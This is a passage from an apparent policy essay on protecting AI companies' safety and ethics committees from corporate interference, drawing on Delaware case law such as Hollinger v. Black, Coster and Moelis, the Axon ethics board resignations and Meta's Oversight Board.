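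The departures might have caused the trouble, or the directors might have left because they saw it coming. To test which was more likely, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who died in office, because a death also removes a board member but doesn't depend on what that member expects to happen. The results fitted better with directors leaving ahead of trouble than with their absence causing it. An earlier version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, examined whether directors quit when they are most needed. Leaving early can protect a director's reputation and spare them a lot of work.

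This supports the idea that a resignation is a useful warning, but it is weaker evidence of the damage from losing critics, because directors who die are not especially likely to have argued with management. Losing the only director who asks hard questions might harm a company more than losing an average one. The researchers also had to infer which departures were surprising, because directors seldom explain why they leave.

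*Boardroom Brawls*, by Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen, examines open disputes involving directors of US public companies. Some concerned managers' conduct and the board's supervision of them, while others were ordinary disagreements about strategy or finance. Share prices tended to fall when the disputes became public. Companies in such fights often have other problems, so the fall can't show the effect of a resignation alone. The sample also misses directors who were just as angry but left quietly, citing personal reasons.

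Since 2004, a listed US company has had to report within four business days when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, if an executive knows of the disagreement. The company must describe the dispute and file any letter the director wrote about it. Axon is listed, but the rule didn't cover its ethics advisers because they were not directors. The public learned their reasons for resigning from a statement they published themselves.

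### Whether the members should have stayed

The order of events in June 2022 supports the case for resigning. The members had voted against the pilot, pleaded with Smith in private and criticized the school plan in public, but Axon went ahead with the plan and stopped only when they resigned. Axon's promise to consult them was also the closest thing they had to a right. If they had stayed after Axon broke it, the company could have kept citing an independent ethics board while treating even consultation as optional.

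Hirschman saw a related danger for officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. Each could believe that leaving would make the policy worse, but their colleagues came to expect their dissent, listened politely and discounted it. A company can treat a regular critic on its ethics board the same way.

The argument for staying is that the members lost information and influence by resigning. They wrote that the board had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of building, and they had known about the armed drone for more than a year before the public did. After they left, they learned of Axon's plans when everyone else did. They also gave up a position from which they had persuaded Axon to drop at least two products. Their resignations made it easier for Axon to start again with a new council, which the three members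 who stayed couldn't prevent.

The members could also have said publicly that they would resign unless Axon suspended the project and consulted them by a set date. If Axon had then paused, all of them would still have been on the board to examine the next proposal. Smith might have waited for the anger over Axon's announcement to fade, and a threat attracts less attention than nine resignations. Still, the members resigned only four days after the announcement, and they could have tried a threat first because resigning would have remained an option and is hard to reverse.

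Members of a committee that can veto a release have a much stronger reason to stay. The nine who resigned at Axon gave up influence and information, but members with a veto would also give up the power to stop a release, and their departure might leave the committee without a quorum. They should use the veto first and resign only if the company's board overrules or replaces them. If a release needs the committee's approval, members can refuse it and then leave with less risk, because the release still can't go ahead while their seats are empty.

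## Court limits and protective terms

A company can have the legal power to change an oversight body and still lose in court for using it. Delaware judges can undo a lawful step because of the reasons behind it, but they do so rarely, and mostly to protect stockholders' votes. The people who design an oversight body therefore also need terms that protect it without a judge's help.

### Lawful steps that judges undo

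The rule comes from a dispute over the date of an annual meeting at Chris-Craft Industries. In the fall of 1971, a group of stockholders wanted to replace the company's management at the meeting, which the bylaws set for January 11, 1972. The group told the SEC of its plans on October 16. At a directors' meeting on October 18, management moved the annual meeting up to December 8. That left the group little time to clear its campaign material with the SEC and win over other stockholders. Management was also refusing to give the group a list of stockholders.

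Delaware's statute allowed the directors to change the date, and management argued that it had complied strictly. Justice Herrmann (1971) wrote for the majority of the Delaware Supreme Court in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc* that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The court restored the January date. The chief justice dissented, partly because he thought the stockholders had sued too late, although they had filed five days after learning of the change.

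### How Conrad Black abolished a committee

The closest precedent for abolishing an oversight committee comes from Hollinger International, the company Conrad Black built, which owned the *Chicago Sun-Times* and Britain's *Daily Telegraph*. Black controlled 72.8% of its votes through a chain of holding companies, although his economic stake was only about 15%. In May 2003 a large stockholder demanded an investigation into more than $70 million that the company had paid to Black and other executives, and the board formed a special committee to conduct one.

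That November, Black signed an agreement with the company. He stepped down as chief executive and promised to repay money and lead a search for the best deal for all stockholders. He also agreed not to undercut the search by selling his holding company, except in narrow circumstances. He then secretly negotiated to sell the holding company to the Barclay brothers, who wanted the *Telegraph*. When the sale became public in January 2004, the board gave a new Corporate Review Committee the power to resist it. The committee included every director except Black, his wife and one ally.

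Within days Black had his holding company rewrite Hollinger International's bylaws by written consent, which needed no meeting. The new bylaws did several things at once:

- They dissolved the Corporate Review Committee and allowed new committees only by a unanimous vote with every director present.
- They required seven days' written notice of board meetings and a quorum of 80% for most business.
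- They required every director to attend and agree before the board could approve a merger, sell assets worth more than $1 million, fill a vacancy or change the bylaws.

Black didn't have to replace any directors, because he and his two allies held three of the eleven seats and any one of them could now veto an important decision. The 80% quorum meant that nine had to attend, so the three could also stop most meetings by staying away.

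In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine first found that the statute allowed these bylaws. He rejected the company's argument that only the board could abolish a committee it had created, because the statute gives stockholders a broad right to adopt bylaws and ranks bylaws above board resolutions. In an earlier case, *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries*, the Delaware Supreme Court had upheld bylaws that required every director to attend and agree before the board could act.

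Strine then considered why Black had adopted the bylaws, and held that they had no effect. Black had broken his agreement and misled his fellow directors, and he used the bylaws to stop them from repairing the damage. In *Frantz*, by contrast, the majority stockholder had done nothing wrong and was protecting its voting power. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Strine's decision in April 2005, as *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005) records.

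The committee survived because Black had broken promises and deceived others before he abolished it. Strine noted that Black could have refused to compromise in November and used his votes to remove the entire board. A controlling owner who openly dissolves a safety committee, without having made promises or deceived anyone, would have a much better case than Black did. An oversight body therefore has good reason to get promises in writing even if they look hard to enforce, since a broken promise may persuade a court to undo a step that the statute allows.

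The case is also a partial exception to the research on co-option. Black had personally chosen most of the outside directors, who included Henry Kissinger and a former governor of Illinois, and was friendly with them. They still removed him as chairman, and the committee kept meeting after he had abolished it. But they had help from directors who joined in 2003 to investigate the payments, and they moved against Black only after a stockholder had forced them to address the payments.

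### The test since 2023

The current version of the rule comes from a dispute at UIP, a real estate services company with two equal owners. Marion Coster had inherited her half from her husband. When she and the other owner could not agree on directors, she asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to run the company. The board responded by selling a one-third stake to a longtime employee for about $41,000. The sale cut Coster's share from a half to a third and ended both the deadlock and her power to block decisions.

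Chief Justice Seitz (2023), in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.*, combined *Schnell* and the cases that followed it into a single two-step test. Under this test, a board that interferes with an election of directors, or with a stockholder vote in a contest for control, must justify what it did.

1. The board must have faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and acted for proper, unselfish reasons. It can't argue that it simply knows better than the stockholders.
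2. Its response must have been reasonable and no broader than the threat required. It must not have deprived stockholders of a vote or coerced them into voting a particular way.

UIP's board won. Coster wanted a custodian with such broad powers that the appointment could have let clients cancel contracts the company depended on. The trial court called this "an existential crisis". The board had also promised shares to the employee long before the dispute. With three equal owners, Coster could still win a vote by persuading one of the other two.

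Boards have fared worse in court when they changed the number of seats during a fight. Seitz describes the 1988 *Blasius* case, in which the company, Atlas, had seven directors and room for fifteen. A dissident stockholder planned to fill the eight empty seats and take control by 8 to 7. The board quickly filled two of them, leaving only six. The court struck down the appointments even though it believed the directors had acted in good faith. In 2003 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected another board's expansion from five seats to seven, and in 2016 the Court of Chancery stopped a board from cutting the number of seats up for election from three to one.

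Anthropic's trust could rely on these decisions because it holds stock that lets it elect directors. If the rest of Anthropic's board tried to create enough new seats to outnumber the trust's four directors, the trust's position would be a lot like the dissident's in *Blasius*. A safety committee is in a weaker position because stockholders don't elect its members. A board that adds two friendly directors to the committee doesn't take a vote away from anyone. A challenger would have to show that the directors had breached their ordinary duties, and Delaware's courts usually defer to directors who act in good faith.

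Under *Coster*, the directors of an AI company could also argue in its defense that employees were about to leave or that a long delay would ruin the company. After what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, a judge might well believe them.

### Who could sue

Hollinger sued its own controlling owner, and could do so because its independent directors still controlled its lawsuits. If a whole board wants to weaken its own safety committee, the company won't sue, so stockholders would have to. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders who claim that the directors neglected that balance must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less than 2%. Anthropic has been listed on Nasdaq since its share sale in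 November 2026, so a worried foundation could qualify to sue by buying $2 million of its shares. OpenAI isn't listed, so the foundation would need 2% of its shares, which would be worth billions of dollars. A member of the public who owns no shares can't bring this claim against either company.

A director whom the company claims to have removed can ask the Court of Chancery, under section 225, to decide who holds the board seat. This doesn't help someone who has lost only a committee seat, since they are still a director. For a nonprofit, the attorney general can step in, and in some cases the nonprofit's own directors can too.

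Members of an advisory council have almost no legal protection. They are neither directors nor stockholders, and Delaware's corporation law has no rules about how a company must treat its advisers, so any rights they have must come from a contract. Even if Axon's promise to consult its ethics board had been a binding contract, the members would have struggled to put a price on their loss when Axon broke it, and a judge would be reluctant to make a company keep taking advice it no longer wanted. If a company went on advertising a council after dissolving it, customers or investors might claim they had been misled, and winning could bring them money or a correction but would not restore the council.

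### Whether a company can promise to leave a committee alone

If courts protect a committee mainly when someone breaks a promise, a company could help protect its committee by making such a promise. Until recently, it was doubtful whether that promise would bind a Delaware company.

In 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action. The board could have no more than eleven seats, and it had to fill any vacancy left by one of his nominees with another of his nominees. His nominees were also entitled to the same proportion of seats on every committee as they had on the full board, so the board couldn't set up an independent committee without his permission.

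A pension fund that owned shares sued. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (February 2024), Vice Chancellor Laster held that most of these terms were invalid because they took over the board's job of running the company and weren't in the charter. The company had argued that every contract, even an exclusive deal with a supplier, limits its directors in some way. Laster thought judges could tell a supply deal from an arrangement about who governs the company. He held that a stockholder cannot use a contract to decide who sits on a committee. But Moelis himself could propose candidates for the board, and could have put most of the other terms in the charter.

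Moelis wanted these terms so he could keep control. People trying to protect a safety committee would want similar ones, such as a fixed number of seats, a rule for filling vacancies and a say over who serves. Under Laster's ruling, a contract with those terms would have been at risk of being struck down.

The Delaware General Assembly changed the law within six months. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024. A company can now agree in a contract with a current or prospective stockholder not to do certain things, or to do them only with the consent of "one or more persons or bodies". It can also promise that its board will or will not take particular actions. The section also covers older contracts, except those that were already in court.

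An AI company could therefore sell some shares to an independent trust and agree not to abolish its safety committee, add seats to it or replace its members without the trust's consent. The company can make this kind of contract only with a current or prospective stockholder, so a university or a group of advisers with no shares wouldn't qualify. A court won't enforce a term that conflicts with the charter, and a charter can bar the company from signing such contracts. The remedies come from ordinary contract law. Money is a poor remedy for the release of a dangerous model, so the contract should let the trust ask a court to stop the release.

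OpenAI's contract with its nonprofit appears to be of the kind section 122(18) allows. The largest weakness is that the two parties can amend it whenever they both want to. A trust that shares no directors with the company would be much more likely to refuse an amendment.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Moelis without deciding whether Laster had been right about the statute. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the court reasoned that the company could lawfully have adopted the same terms in another way, such as by amending its charter. The terms were therefore at most voidable, meaning they stand unless someone challenges them in time. The pension fund had three years from 2014 to sue but took nine. Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court*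 (2026) notes that the judges largely avoided commenting on the new section. Stockholders can still object to how a company uses such terms in a particular case.

### Protective terms and what they cost

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a board into choices about its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. A company can disable a board through any of these, so a protective term has to cover the one the company is likely to use.

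| Route | Protective term | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sympathetic members | Appointment by an outsider | The outsider may know little about AI or have an agenda |
| Removing a critic | Removal only for cause | Lazy or incompetent members stay |
| Replacing most members after a conflict | Staggered terms | A bad body takes years to repair |
| Adding seats | A fixed number of seats | The body can't quickly add an expert it needs |
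| Leaving seats empty | A deadline for filling vacancies | Hurried appointments |
| Loss of a quorum, or mass resignation | An approval right that holds when the body can't meet | Harmless and useful releases have to wait too |
| A change that nobody outside notices | Notice of membership changes | Some delay and less privacy for members |
| Abolition, or starving the body of staff | Protected funding | The company can't get its money back if the body fails |

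Under **outside appointment**, whoever appoints the members can still weaken the body. At the US privacy board, the president who removed three members also nominates their replacements. Splitting the appointments among several parties reduces this risk. If a university names two members of a safety committee, an attorney general names two and the company names one, the company can't get a majority without influencing at least one of the outside appointers or winning over two of their four appointees. However, it is harder to get three appointers to act on time than one, and some may lose interest after a few years.

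A rule that allows **removal only for cause** gives members little protection if the company decides what counts as cause. "Conduct harmful to the company" could cover a vote against a profitable product, so the rule should list specific misconduct and leave the judgment to someone other than the company. Where the company writes the rule also matters, because a bylaw can't override a statute. *Frechter v. Zier* (Zeberkiewicz and Norman, 2017) describes a decision that struck down a bylaw requiring a two-thirds vote to remove directors, because the statute lets a simple majority remove them. A Delaware company that wants its directors to be removable only for cause generally also has to stagger their terms.

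**Staggered terms** slow a company's efforts to replace committee members. Suppose a committee has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A company that wants to replace three critics has to wait at least two years, even if their terms are the next three to end and the first ends tomorrow. If all five terms ended on the same day, the company could replace everyone at once. Two years is a long time compared with how long an AI model is in use, so a company would gain little by packing the committee to win one dispute.

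The rule on the **number of seats** should stop the board from removing seats as well as adding them, because cutting two critics' seats can also change the majority. An odd number of seats makes ties less likely. A company that needs flexibility could let the oversight body's existing members approve an extra seat, since they are unlikely to vote to dilute their own influence.

A **deadline for vacancies** needs a consequence. A company that is reluctant to fill a seat will let a 60-day deadline pass if nothing happens on day 61. The charter or contract could transfer the appointment to the remaining members or an outsider on that day, which would give the company a reason to fill the seat while it still has the choice.

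If an **approval right survives an empty committee**, the members could freeze every release the company has planned by resigning together. The threat might make management listen, but a freeze would also delay a patch for a security flaw that hackers were already using. Protective terms cannot and should not stop members from resigning, but they should exempt urgent fixes from the approval right and set a deadline for filling vacancies so that the freeze ends.

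**Notice of membership changes** probably offers more protection relative to its burden than any other term on the list. The company gives up no power and loses perhaps three weeks, the period OpenAI's California agreement already sets for other matters. Notice is useful only if it goes to somebody who can act on it, such as an attorney general, a trust with a contract or a large stockholder. Speed also matters in court. The stockholders at Chris-Craft won after filing within five days, while the pension fund at Moelis lost after waiting nine years.

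These terms also depend on one another, because the company can use whichever route is still open. If members are removable only for cause but the number of seats isn't fixed, the company can add members to outvote its critics. If the number is fixed but vacancies have no deadline, it can wait for critics to leave and keep their seats empty. And if the terms are in a resolution that the board can repeal by a simple majority, the board can remove them all. A few terms in the charter are safer than many in a committee's own rules.

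### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to combine several of these terms. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board to hear appeals against decisions to remove social media posts or leave them up, and the board has also ruled on AI-generated images. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law. The board's recommendations on Meta's wider policies are only advisory.

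Meta pays the members and staff of its Oversight Board through a separate trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for violating its code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case. Meta chose the first co-chairs and, with them, the other original members. After that, the board was to propose new members for the trustees to appoint. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier use the board as an example of an oversight body outside the company it oversees.

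Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protection than Google's council or Axon's ethics board had. If Meta dislikes a ruling, it can't dismiss the members who made it or immediately stop their pay. But the money eventually runs out, and the board then depends on Meta for more. The board cut staff in 2024.

A company can bypass a well-protected oversight body, as Meta did in 2025 while the board was still deciding cases. In January, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April, the board criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights. Meta had left the board's members and funding alone, but it had made these major changes in an area where the board could only advise. An AI company could do the same by giving a secure, well-funded committee a veto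 over new chatbots but not over the models the company uses internally.

### If the body is wrong

Terms that protect a committee from interference also make it harder to correct when it performs badly. Its members could misjudge a risk and hold back a model that would have helped people. They could be captured by a competitor, a government or a political movement as easily as by the company. Or they could split evenly and decide nothing, as UIP's owners did. Anthropic's founders worried about such failures when they let a large supermajority of stockholders change its trust without the trustees' consent. A company that can't correct its oversight body risks having unaccountable overseers instead of unaccountable executives.

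One reply is that the protection only has to outlast the dispute. A charter could let the board change the committee's membership by an ordinary vote but delay the effect for six months, or until the committee has ruled on every release already before it. The board could then fix a committee that keeps making mistakes, but couldn't change its members to win a pending decision. The company would be bound by a mistaken ruling for up to six months, which is a real disadvantage if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.

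Another protective term is a public override. The charter could let two-thirds of the full board overrule the committee, provided that the board publishes its reasons. This would weaken a committee whose veto is secure. But most boards can already get around their committees by repealing a resolution or adding a member, often without anyone outside learning of it. Replacing those methods with a public override would make their committees stronger.

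Capture is harder to deal with. Disclosure rules and a ban on outside payments can address the case of a member whose institute takes money from a competitor, but they don't stop a committee from slowly coming to share the views of whoever appoints it. Term limits and having more than one appointer help a little, though the appointers' own views may shift in the same direction.

The designers have to decide in advance whether a tied vote blocks a release or allows it. If the rule blocks a release by mistake, the company loses money and some users wait for a product they would have liked. Mistakenly allowing one may cause harm that nobody can reverse, particularly if the company publishes the model's weights, since it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. That favors requiring approval for the most dangerous models, but it is a poor argument for requiring it for everything, because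 a committee that can hold up routine updates will make enough expensive mistakes to give the company a good excuse to get rid of it.
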